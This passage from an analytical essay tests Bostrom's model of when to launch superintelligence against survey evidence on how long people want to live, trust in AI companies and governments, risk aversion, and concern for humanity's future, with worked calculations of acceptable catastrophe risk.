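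To isolate the effect of health, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked the same 1,000 people whether they would choose to live to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely under different conditions. When they would keep only a youthful mind or only a youthful body, about 65% chose 85. When they would keep both, 797 chose 120 or more, and 42% of the whole sample chose an unlimited life. Seeing the scenarios together may have led people to give different answers, and one of the researchers worked for a foundation that promotes longer healthy lives. In a second survey of 1,500 people, guaranteeing health made less difference, raising the share who wanted to reach 120 from 57% to 74%.

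Other studies also suggest that the prospect of decline puts people off a long life. In *To Live or Die*, a survey of 715 students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, 26% wanted to live to 100 or beyond and 21% did not even want to reach 80. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* reports that 1,500 Japanese people in 2018 wanted to live to 77 on average, less than the life expectancy of either sex. People with money troubles, illness or little company tended to want shorter lives. In *Willingness to Live Under Impairment*, Paula de Couto, Rupprecht and colleagues (2024) found that middle-aged Germans who feared becoming a burden were less willing to live with an impairment.

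In a National Geographic survey of 1,000 US adults, 61% said they would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could (McKeever, 2026, *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*). But 64% would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline, and only 9% thought of ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat.

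The survey also asked something close to a pace question about longevity research. After hearing that treatments such as cellular reprogramming, which aims to make old cells behave like young ones, might cause cancer or uncontrolled cell growth, 48% wanted clinical trials to go ahead only with extreme caution and 13% wanted them to go ahead rapidly. Although the question was not about AI, the research it described was meant to lengthen life. Making the medical benefits of AI more vivid might therefore do less to make people impatient than the timing models suggest.

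Older people want longer lives somewhat less than younger people do. In Pew's survey, 34% of those aged 50 and over would take the treatments, compared with 42% of younger adults. This could explain part of the age gap in views on AI, but the difference is small and may come from the question's wording. A treatment that slows ageing would prolong youth for a 30-year-old but old age for a 75-year-old. Bostrom assumes that medicine would make the 75-year-old young again, and when Donner and colleagues promised youth, answers varied little with age.

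The model also applies to people who don't want to live for centuries. A 75-year-old with ten years left might want to be healthy until 120 and then die. If a success gave them exactly that, the limit on *b*, at a 10% risk and with 3% discounting, would rise only from 3.4% to 5%. It would rise more, tenfold to 34%, if they valued the additional years in the original calculation at a tenth of ordinary ones.

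### Is seventy years enough?

Some people feel that a life can be complete, so that dying at 85 is not a tragedy in the way that dying at 40 is. Bostrom calls a strong version of this the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but living far beyond that makes a person little better off. He concedes that if this were right, the best launch date for society would be significantly later, because success would lose much of its value and young people would risk losing the decades they need to complete their lives.

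The view that a person can have lived a full life does less to explain why old people are cautious. On this view, an 80-year-old already has, so they have little to gain or lose from an AI launch and would be indifferent to its timing. If old people strongly prefer delay, they must value the years they have left or care about people who have not yet lived full lives.

Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it rests on confusing age with the things that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness, dependence and the deaths of friends. An extra decade of those may hold little appeal, but he sees no reason why a decade of restored health, among friends and relatives who have also survived, should be worth less to someone who has already lived seventy years. The surveys mostly support him, because people's answers changed so much when they were promised health. Yet 14% in the hobby pollster's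 survey turned down eternal youth even with a way out, and a fifth of Donner and colleagues' respondents chose to die at 85 when they could have kept both mind and body young, so some people evidently find a long life unappealing for reasons that medicine can't remove.

Bostrom also points to a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. Researchers asked how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on their behalf had expected them to give up more, and patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time. This is good evidence that younger people underestimate how much the very old want to live, and a reason to give less weight to a healthy 40-year-old who says they don't want to reach 100. It doesn't show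 that the patients would have wanted another thousand years. People who won't give up two months of a year to spend the other ten in excellent health might also be reluctant to risk their remaining time on the launch of a superintelligence.

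## Distrust of who would benefit

A person can expect AI to transform medicine and still doubt that the results will reach them. In May, CBS News (2026) asked Americans what AI companies were trying to do. Of those surveyed, 71% said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances and 78% said they wanted more power for themselves, so at least 49% said both. Among people aged 65 and over, 79% gave each answer, so at least 58% gave both.

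Many people with high hopes for AI still want more oversight. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found that 43% of those who expected AI to be very good for the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

Distrust of this kind can mean doubting that companies will act responsibly, that governments can control them, or that ordinary people will share in the gains. These doubts have different effects in a timing model, and some give a person less reason to wait.

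### Companies, government and a share of the gains

Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30 the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup asked about businesses in general, but people are doubtful about AI developers too. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. When YouGov had an AI system interview Americans about the technology, 32% talked about corporate responsibility, mostly negatively.

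In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 74% of respondents trusted health care providers at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 47% for technology companies. Most patients would get a treatment for ageing from a doctor, so fewer people may expect to miss out than distrust of AI companies suggests. But doctors don't usually decide what a new drug costs or whether an insurer will pay for it.

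Confidence in government is lower still. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Much of this distrust seems to depend on who is in office. As the presidency passed to a Republican, the share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. But many people would not be reassured by a change of party. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

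The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked in May how likely AI was to "create economic gains that benefit everyone". 8% thought it very likely and 28% somewhat likely, while 24% thought it slightly unlikely and 39% very unlikely. Because the question specifies "everyone", a person who expects nine in ten people to gain should still answer "unlikely". The answers may also reflect views of the economy more than views of AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that a vast majority of Americans thought the country was rigged for the elite.

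Three weeks later, YouGov found that 37% of Americans expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse. For the economy, 17% expected a positive effect and 41% a negative one. People were therefore gloomier about the economy than about themselves, which is the opposite of what we would see if most expected to miss out on gains that others would enjoy. YouGov sees the same pattern on many other subjects, so it may just be a habit of expecting one's own life to go better than other people's.

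Older people's caution about AI may come partly from doubt that the gains will be shared. In YouGov polling, fewer than a third of those aged 45 and over thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with 45% of those under 30. Distrust of government doesn't follow the same pattern. In the CBS News poll, 36% of people aged 65 and over thought government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, slightly more than the 32% of all adults who did.

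### The chance of getting the treatment

Doubts about access lower *b*, the chance that a successful launch would greatly lengthen a person's life. It is the product of two other chances, the chance *c* that a treatment comes to exist and the chance *a* that this person gets it if it does:

*b* = *c* × *a*.

With a 10% risk of catastrophe and 3% discounting, the lowest *b* that justified a launch was about 14% for a person with 40 years left and 3.4% for a person with ten. Someone with 40 years left who is 80% sure that the treatment will exist, and sees a one-in-six chance of getting it if it does, has a *b* of 13% and should refuse the launch. Someone with ten years left and the same confidence in the treatment should refuse only if they put their chance of getting it below about 4%.

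Other doubts affect different parts of the model. A person who thinks AI companies are careless will assign a higher probability to catastrophe, and may also doubt that anyone would pause before using a dangerous system. Both are reasons to want slower development now. But a person who thinks governments are incompetent may expect little safety progress during a delay, which makes waiting less worthwhile. Someone who distrusts everybody could reasonably conclude that a delay would lead to more deaths and achieve nothing.

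The chance of getting the treatment, *a*, may also depend on the launch date. If a delay gave voters time to secure a right to treatment, *a* would rise and waiting would become more attractive. If it gave a few companies time to entrench themselves, *a* would fall.

### Treatments that spread slowly

Medical advances have usually spread well beyond the rich eventually. Effective drug combinations for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year. About a decade later, after generic manufacturers cut the price and foreign donors paid much of the bill, large numbers of people in Africa were taking them too. Superintelligence might also make treatments much cheaper to produce. On this view, a distrustful person should still expect to get the treatment, but late.

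But millions of people with HIV died during that decade, and a delay matters most to those with little time left. If the treatment takes ten years to reach people, and their ordinary risk of death stays constant until then, a person with a life expectancy of 40 years has a 78% chance of living to receive it, and a person with a life expectancy of ten years has a 37% chance. The table gives the lowest *b* at which a launch is worthwhile, again with a 10% risk and 3% discounting. *b* is the chance that the treatment will eventually be offered to people like them, whether or not they live to see it.

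| Time until the treatment arrives | 40 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 14% | 3.4% |
| 10 years | 24% | 13% |
| 20 years | 42% | 46% |

If the delay is longer than about 19 years, the older person should be more reluctant than the younger one. The history of medicine should therefore reassure a 40-year-old who fears missing out much more than an 80-year-old. If older people expect longevity treatments to reach the rich first and everyone else decades later, their caution is consistent with self-interest.

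### Domination by a few

The HIV drugs spread partly because patients could protest, voters could pressure governments and companies could profit by selling to more people. Ordinary people might lose that influence if a small group controlled a superintelligence. Critics of Bostrom's model object that it leaves out outcomes in which people survive but a few rulers dominate them permanently.

How much this matters depends on what life under those rulers would be like. Take the choice between launching now and never launching, for a person with 40 years left who discounts at 3%. Suppose that a launch either gives them a 1,400-year life expectancy or leads to a single bad outcome. The highest chance of that outcome they should accept is then:

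| Bad outcome | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| A normal lifespan at half the present quality of life | 61% |
| Immediate death | 44% |
| A 1,400-year life expectancy, each year as bad as a year now is good | 22% |
| The same, with each year ten times as bad | 4% |

Mild domination deters people less than death does, because they would keep part of their present life. Lasting misery is a much stronger deterrent, and the medicine that could keep people young could also prolong their suffering. A person who thinks lasting misery has even a one-in-twenty chance, and would be ten times as bad as life now is good, should refuse a launch that carries no risk of extinction.

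One reply is that rulers with machines for every task would have no use for servants and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. This assumes that they care mainly about wealth, but some people enjoy power over others, and a superintelligence could remove whatever now restrains them. The likelihood of any of this is very hard to judge, and a person's estimate will probably depend on how much they trust the people in charge.

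Bostrom also allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years would therefore barely pass his simplest test. If everyone had the same chance of surviving, each person would face the same gamble as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. But this average doesn't work for people who believe the wealthy and well connected would take most of the places, because they would not put their own chance at 3%.

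Fear of domination is a reason for delay only if delay makes shared control more likely. Someone who expects power to become more concentrated every year might want an earlier launch. The 78% who told CBS News that AI companies were seeking more power may have meant anything from market share to permanent rule, so the figure doesn't show how many people fear domination.

### Whether people with more trust want more speed

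Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a survey of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023. They measured support for slowing AI on a seven-point scale and estimated how it varied with trust in companies, government and AI itself, along with age, gender, income and other characteristics. They reported the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers differ. People whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher supported slowing AI by 0.27 standard deviations less, as the distrust explanation predicts.

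Trust in government had the opposite association, with each additional standard deviation of trust linked to 0.23 more support for slowing AI. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust the government think it can oversee AI effectively. This fits the idea that waiting is worth more to people who expect somebody to use the time well. But the way the survey measured these attitudes may partly explain the result. Two of the three questions about slowing AI mentioned government regulation, so a person who wanted slower AI but disliked government could score low. The trust index also included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The question that asked only about trust in governments was negatively correlated with support for slowing AI (−0.28).

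Distrust of companies seems too weak to explain why a majority favors caution. Average support for slowing AI was 4.79, where 4 is neutral. If the whole association between trust in companies and support for slowing AI were causal, average support would fall by about 0.4 points if everyone's trust rose by one standard deviation, from an average of 3.3 to about 5.2 on a seven-point scale. That would leave support at 4.4, still above neutral.

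Perceived risk was a stronger predictor than any kind of trust. When Bullock and colleagues controlled for it, the association with trust in companies fell from −0.27 to −0.14. This may be because distrusting the companies leads people to think AI is more dangerous, or because people who already fear AI come to distrust the companies that make it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

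Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no significant link between trust in technology firms or government and agreement that AI requires regulation. But they asked about regulation in general rather than the pace of AI. They also compared people who saw similar risks in AI, which would hide much of the effect of distrust if it works mainly by making AI seem riskier.

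Other studies link trust to views about AI, though again not to views on its pace. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes research by David and colleagues in which people who trusted technology corporations were more willing to let them regulate themselves. Yang and colleagues found that people who trusted scientists were more supportive of developing AI.

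Changes over time fit the distrust explanation less well. According to Gallup, trust in businesses' use of AI was somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023, yet the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast probably grew. Young adults lost the most trust between 2025 and 2026, but there is no good evidence that they have become more eager than older people to slow AI down.

An experiment would be more convincing. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one, but they varied the features of proposed regulations, not people's trust. A pollster could tell a random half of respondents that the law would guarantee everyone affordable access to any AI-developed treatment, then ask all respondents how fast AI should develop. If doubts about access were behind much of the caution, the half told about the guarantee should want AI noticeably sooner than the other half.

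### Trust in Britain and other countries

In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country covered. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that distrust of AI brands is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. A column in The Manila Times (2026) links trust in government to enthusiasm for AI, and gives South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden as examples of countries far more excited about AI than the United States.

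People can be enthusiastic about AI without wanting it sooner, and trust is a poor predictor of what they want governments to prioritize. Stanford HAI reproduces a survey by Ipsos and Google that asked people to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields with AI and protecting industries through regulation. In both Singapore and the United States, 53% chose science and medicine, despite the huge difference in trust between the two countries. The share was 54% in Britain but only 46% in India. The survey gave only a narrow reason for regulation, protecting industries, and Google has an interest in the answer.

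Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment gives the distrust explanation somewhat more support. People chose between pairs of proposed regulations, and the preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to be statistically significant in China. This roughly fits the distrust explanation, since confidence in government regulation of AI was much higher in China and India than in Britain or the United States in the 2023 KPMG study. But Lundgren and Tallberg think a stronger wish for economic growth could plausibly explain the pattern, and seven countries are too few to separate the two explanations.

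British respondents also preferred government control of AI to self-regulation by companies, as did respondents in the United States, Germany and China. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Low confidence in government evidently doesn't lead people in Britain or the United States to prefer self-regulation.

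## Aversion to risk

Few people would agree to a coin flip in which heads doubled their remaining life and tails killed them at once. For someone with 40 years left, accepting and refusing both give 40 years on average, so a person who cared only about the average would be indifferent. Bostrom suspects people might still refuse if heads also brought an extra year of life or $10,000. The likely reason is that the 40 years they would gain are worth less to them than the 40 they would risk. If so, a 1,400-year life is worth much less than 35 times the value of a 40-year life, and the timing models overstate the case for an early launch.

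### How fast extra years lose value

Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which *x* years of life have the value

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

The risk-aversion coefficient γ sets how quickly extra years lose value. Every year counts equally when γ is zero, but when it is 0.26, doubling the number of years multiplies their value by only 1.67.

A person with any γ above zero would refuse the coin flip, so a refusal reveals very little about how risk-averse they are. The length of life they would need on heads before they accepted is more informative. With a γ of 0.26, a person with 40 years left would need about 102 years, or two and a half times their remaining life. With a γ of 0.9, they would need about 41,000 years, or 1,024 times their remaining life.

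Bostrom uses 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35 as low, medium and high values of γ. They come from health economics. Health economists typically estimate that the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.65 to 0.85, and γ is one minus that power. Bostrom cites Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), who estimated such curves for life in various states of health, and Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006), who found that a power curve predicted best overall.

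With this formula, an immediate launch is better than never launching for a person with 40 years left if

*p* < 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).

With discounting, the fraction becomes the ratio of the two discounted lives, which is 18.2/32.6 at a rate of 3%. The highest acceptable risks are then:

| γ | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 39% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 35% |
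| 0.35 | 90% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 6% |
| 0.97 | 10% | 2% |

Within Bostrom's range, risk aversion lowers the limit much less than a 3% discount rate does. Lowering the limit to 10% would require a γ of about 0.97 without discounting or 0.82 with it, and both values are far above the estimates.

The effect on the launch date is also moderate. Suppose safety improves by 10% a year, life after a success is twice as good, and the person discounts at 3%. Raising γ from zero to 0.26 lengthens the best wait from nothing to about a year if the risk starts at 20%, and from 6.7 years to about 8.4 if it starts at 50%.

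Very risk-averse people might never launch. With a γ of 0.9 and a starting risk of 20%, the same person should plan to wait about six and a half years. But if they redo the calculation on that date, with the risk now near 10%, they should wait about three more years. The formula includes only future years, so it always treats dying on launch day as losing everything, however long they have already waited. Bostrom raises the possibility of endless postponement for a different reason, that people discount the immediate future especially steeply, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

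### When no risk is acceptable

Once γ reaches 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *x*, which is minus infinity at zero. Dying now is then infinitely bad, and no finite number of extra years can make up for even a one-in-a-million chance of it. This can't describe real people, who accept a small risk of death for a minor benefit when they cross a busy road to buy coffee.

Part of the problem is that the formula counts only years from today onward. If a 40-year-old also counts the 40 years they have already lived, dying now leaves them with a life of 40 years instead of nothing. The highest acceptable risk, without discounting, is then about 81% at a γ of 1 and 49% at a γ of 2. Jones's curvature of 2 isn't comparable, because it describes how extra consumption loses value, while γ here describes how extra years do. A particular γ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which years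 it applies to.

It is also doubtful whether estimates based on choices about decades apply to centuries. Suppose a person feels that the first 20 years of a 40-year life are worth 60% of the whole. A power curve with a γ of 0.26 fits that answer, and so does an exponential curve, on which the value of a life approaches a ceiling as the life gets longer. The two curves stay close together over 40 years, so no survey about ordinary lifespans can settle which is right. But at 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk without discounting is 93% on the power curve and only 45% on the exponential one.

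With 3% discounting, the two curves give almost the same limit, 35% and 36%, because the discounted lives are only 18 and 33 years long. Bostrom also tried an exponential curve and found broadly similar launch dates, except where discounting was low and life after a success was much better. But combining a discount rate with these estimates of γ may count the same preference twice, since people who give later years less weight in a survey may do so simply because those years are later.

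### Risks that other people impose

People judge a one-in-ten chance of death differently depending on whether they chose it or a company in another country chose it for them, but the formula treats the two as the same. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on nuclear power, compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimated benefits for a range of activities. He concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts risks from voluntary activities such as skiing about 1,000 times as high as those from involuntary ones such as electricity generation.

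If Starr's ratio applied to AI, it would matter far more than γ. A person who would accept a 35% risk in an operation they chose would accept only a 0.035% risk in a launch imposed by someone else. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the risk would take 60 years to fall that far. But Starr inferred his ratio from accident statistics for small, familiar risks, and there is no good reason to expect exactly the same ratio for a danger to everyone alive.

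Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by how risky they were. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. Ratings of 81 hazards showed that two broad qualities shaped people's views. One was dread, which covers uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly distributed harm. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers new hazards and those that scientists understand poorly. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Slovic and his colleagues suspected that much of the apparent dislike of involuntary risks was really a dislike of catastrophic and unfair ones.

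Superintelligence would score high on both qualities. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) provides some evidence of this. In the survey, 1,100 people rated the likelihood and risk of possible developments over the next ten years on scales from −100% to 100%. They rated criminal misuse of AI at 68% for both. They rated AI that humans can no longer control 50 points lower for likelihood, at 18%, but only 11 points lower for risk, at 57%. They considered it fairly unlikely that AI would decide about people's deaths, at −33%, but still rated the risk at 51%. Perceived risk seems to depend on much more than perceived likelihood.

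Dread does not seem to be the main reason for caution, because warnings of extinction move people less than warnings about work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. In a survey that the hobby pollster nablatheta reported in *My hobby*, 57% worried about losing control of AI, 56% about jobs and wages, and 70% about misinformation and deepfakes. People also do not mainly fear machines with aims of their own. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

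*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) explains, in discussing safety thresholds for AI, that Starr also distinguished between individual and societal risk, which often conflict. A terminally ill person might gladly take a 30% risk for a cure and still think it outrageous to expose their whole town to the same risk. A poll on the pace of AI concerns societal risk, while the timing model considers only individual risk when it estimates prudential interests.

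### Causing deaths and allowing them

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked participants to imagine an epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but kill some children itself. Ritov and Baron asked participants how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 children they would accept before refusing to vaccinate their own child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival should accept anything below 10. Many participants set a lower limit, which averaged about 5, so they treated a death caused by the vaccine as roughly twice as bad as one caused by the disease.

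Any deaths from a launch, like deaths from the vaccine, would result from an action, whereas people who die of old age during a delay die because nobody acted. Giving twice the weight to years of life that a launch would destroy lowers the highest acceptable risk from 44% to 28% for a person with 40 years left, at 3% discounting and a γ of zero. That is a bigger reduction than Bostrom's medium γ produces, but most people would still find a 28% limit alarming. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) also disputed how common this bias is in decisions about vaccines.

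It is also unclear which choice about AI counts as inaction. Companies are already building more powerful systems, so a government that does nothing lets them continue, and a pause requires action. Some people also think holding back would be wrong. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 35.6% of Americans thought it would be irresponsible not to create AI, and 49.5% disagreed with the claim that creating it would be wrong whatever the benefits, though the question was about AI in general, not superintelligence.

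### Unknown odds

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer knows the probability of a house fire. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an AI researcher who says 10% may just mean that they are enormously uncertain. This uncertainty makes no difference in the launch-or-never calculation, where a risk of exactly 10% leads to the same decision as an even chance that the risk is zero or 20%.

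Many people care whether the odds of a bet are known. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995), Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked 141 students what they would pay for a bet that won $100 if they guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held an unknown mixture. Students who saw both bags offered an average of $24.34 for the known mixture and $14.85 for the unknown one. When separate groups each saw only one bag, they offered about the same amount, $17.94 for the known mixture and $18.42 for the unknown one. People seem to dislike unknown odds mainly when they can compare them with known odds.

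Most polls on AI mention no other risk, so a dislike of unknown odds may not affect the answers much. It might affect them more if pollsters reminded people how many die of old age and disease, which Bostrom thinks people should bear in mind. The odds of dying from these causes are well known, and the odds of surviving superintelligence might look even less attractive by comparison. Wanting to wait is also sensible if tests could reveal the true risk, as in the version of the timing model with safety tests. In that case, a person who dislikes unknown odds and a person who wants more information would give a pollster the same answer.

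### How large people think the danger is

Many Americans tell pollsters that the chance of catastrophe is substantial. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In the same poll, 48% said AI was good enough and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits.

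Words such as "significant" are hard to turn into numbers, but some surveys give numerical estimates. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, cites a Public First poll in its list *Polls and surveys* in which people in Britain put the chance of extinction from AI at 9%, close to experts' estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. People who chose to attend the event, which was held at Harvard, gave a median of about 50% before it began. Estimates from forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus are lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 their mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 points of it.

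Public estimates of extinction risk from AI should be treated with some caution. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a report on a 2023 survey, warns that people may not understand what different probabilities imply and that the wording of a question could easily change their answers. Open questions avoid suggesting an answer, and when the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, 34% included AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but almost all of that 27% left AI out of their two most important issues. This suggests that they did not mean "likely" in the way they would if they were discussing their own medical diagnosis.

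Taken literally, though, that answer makes caution self-interested even without risk aversion. If "likely" means more than 50%, the risk is above the 44% limit for a person with 40 years left who discounts at 3%. Someone who agrees with the British figure of 9%, however, would need a γ of about 0.84 to refuse a launch, more than twice Bostrom's highest value. In the Politico poll, at least 11% of respondents backed a pause without calling the risk either significant or almost certain. If they think the risk is small, ordinary risk aversion is probably not their reason.

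None of these pollsters asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for the benefits. The Future of Life Institute came closest, finding that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Axios points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, though Bostrom's heart patient might well accept that risk in an operation. To learn what people would accept, a pollster would have to describe the benefit, the danger, and what would happen to respondents if they refused the risk.

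### Older people and risk

Older people generally describe themselves as less willing to take risks. Rui Mata, Anika Josef and Ralph Hertwig (2016) analysed answers from 147,118 people in 77 countries who rated how similar they were to someone who values adventure and risk-taking. In most countries, older people rated themselves as less similar. The decline with age was weaker in countries where life was harder. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2017) followed the same people over time in Germany and the Netherlands, which helps to separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Willingness to take risks fell with age until about 65 and then levelled off.

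The difference is less clear when people make actual choices. Mata and colleagues (2011) combined 29 comparisons of younger and older adults, with 4,093 participants. When the experimenters stated the odds, the two groups took similar risks in most tasks. The groups differed more when people had to learn the odds from experience, with older adults taking more risks in some tasks and fewer in others. These were mostly choices about small sums of money or points, so they may not show how people would treat risks to their lives.

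Older people's greater caution would cancel out their larger stake in speed only if their γ were much higher. With 3% discounting and a γ of 0.26, a person with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 27% in the launch-or-never calculation, and a person with ten years left should accept up to 66%. The older person would need a γ of about 0.79, three times the younger person's, to have the same 27% limit. They would then refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of death unless the other outcome gave them at least 27 times their remaining life. The surveys of self-described caution can't be converted into values of γ, but a threefold difference seems implausible when older and younger people choose so similarly with stated odds.

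Older people might also be more cautious because they think a catastrophe is more likely. In the 2023 survey about the extinction statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree. But young people's views of AI have since worsened, and the Politico poll found concern in every age group. The difference in beliefs would also have to be large for refusing a launch to be an older person's best decision. With a γ of 0.26, a person with ten years left should refuse only if they put the risk above 66%, and in the Politico poll only the 17% who answered "almost certain" clearly put it that high.

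## Values that reach beyond one's own survival

A grandmother who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of her grandchildren or her country rather than her own remaining years. Pollsters invite such answers by asking whether AI is developing too fast without mentioning the respondent's own interests.

When Bostrom's paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children, the survival of the world, and a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but readers disagreed about how strong they are.

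### Do people care about humanity's future?

One commenter thought that most people care strongly, though inconsistently, about the future of humanity. Governments plan climate rules decades ahead and expect nuclear waste stores to hold for hundreds of years. The commenter also predicted that practically all politicians would say it would be a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died.

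Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, replied that this concern seems weak by almost every measure. Birth rates are falling worldwide, people save little for the distant future, and political debate is nearly always about the living. Climate change is an exception, but even there people keep putting cheap fossil fuels first. Barnett argued that concern for humanity would have to be very strong to outweigh people's interest in whether they get Alzheimer's disease or whether their parents die.

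Birth rates are weak evidence of how much people care about humanity's survival. A couple who stop at one child have usually thought about money, housing and careers, and may still be horrified by the idea of everyone's children dying. Falling birth rates suggest that few people feel a duty to add to the population, but someone can reject that duty and still want humanity to continue.

Savings are also a poor measure of how much people care about someone, because people who save too little for retirement presumably still care about themselves. If they save too little because they care less about distant years, a life of 1,400 years is also worth less to them.

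Climate policy is stronger evidence because it shows how people act when protecting later generations costs them money. But each country pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so even people who care a lot about later generations may be unwilling to pay. The nuclear waste example may instead overstate this concern, since people who live near a waste store want it to be safe for their own sake.

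Bostrom took a middle position in the discussion, saying that governments behave more as if they were trying to benefit their present citizens than giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He added that they care relatively little about living people in other countries, so their behaviour doesn't match a person-affecting view either.

Barnett's method also has an awkward consequence, which came up in a separate debate about pausing AI. If spending shows what people care about, they apparently don't care much about dying of old age, because society spends very little on research into ageing itself. A reasonable reply is that much of ordinary medicine exists to keep older people alive, and that anti-smoking campaigns also slow a kind of ageing. The method's results therefore depend heavily on which spending one counts.

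People in that debate also guessed how much existential risk common-sense morality would accept to have AI a year sooner. One guess was about 0.1 percentage points and another was closer to one point. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who accepts one point per year should wait about seven years, while someone who accepts only 0.1 points should wait about 29.

### How strong the concern would have to be

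The launch-or-never calculation gives some support to Barnett's claim that only a very strong concern would outweigh self-interest. A person with 40 years left who discounts at 3% accepts a risk of up to 44% when only their own life counts. If they regard the end of humanity as a further loss, as bad as their own death, their limit falls to 28%. For the limit to fall to 5%, they would have to regard it as about 14 times as bad as their own death. A person with ten years left would have to regard it as about 60 times as bad to reach the same limit.

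Some parents might say that without hesitation about their children, though perhaps not about humanity in the abstract. But the calculation assumes that people see a conflict between humanity's safety and their own chance of a very long life. Pollsters don't mention that chance, and few respondents are likely to think of it themselves. If respondents see no reason against caution, even a mild concern for the future can decide their answer. The polls are therefore compatible with Barnett's view that the concern is weak.

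### How people judge human extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people think extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths it involves. They asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Humanity can recover from the second outcome. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version, thought the bigger difference was between the second and third outcomes, because only the third ends humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

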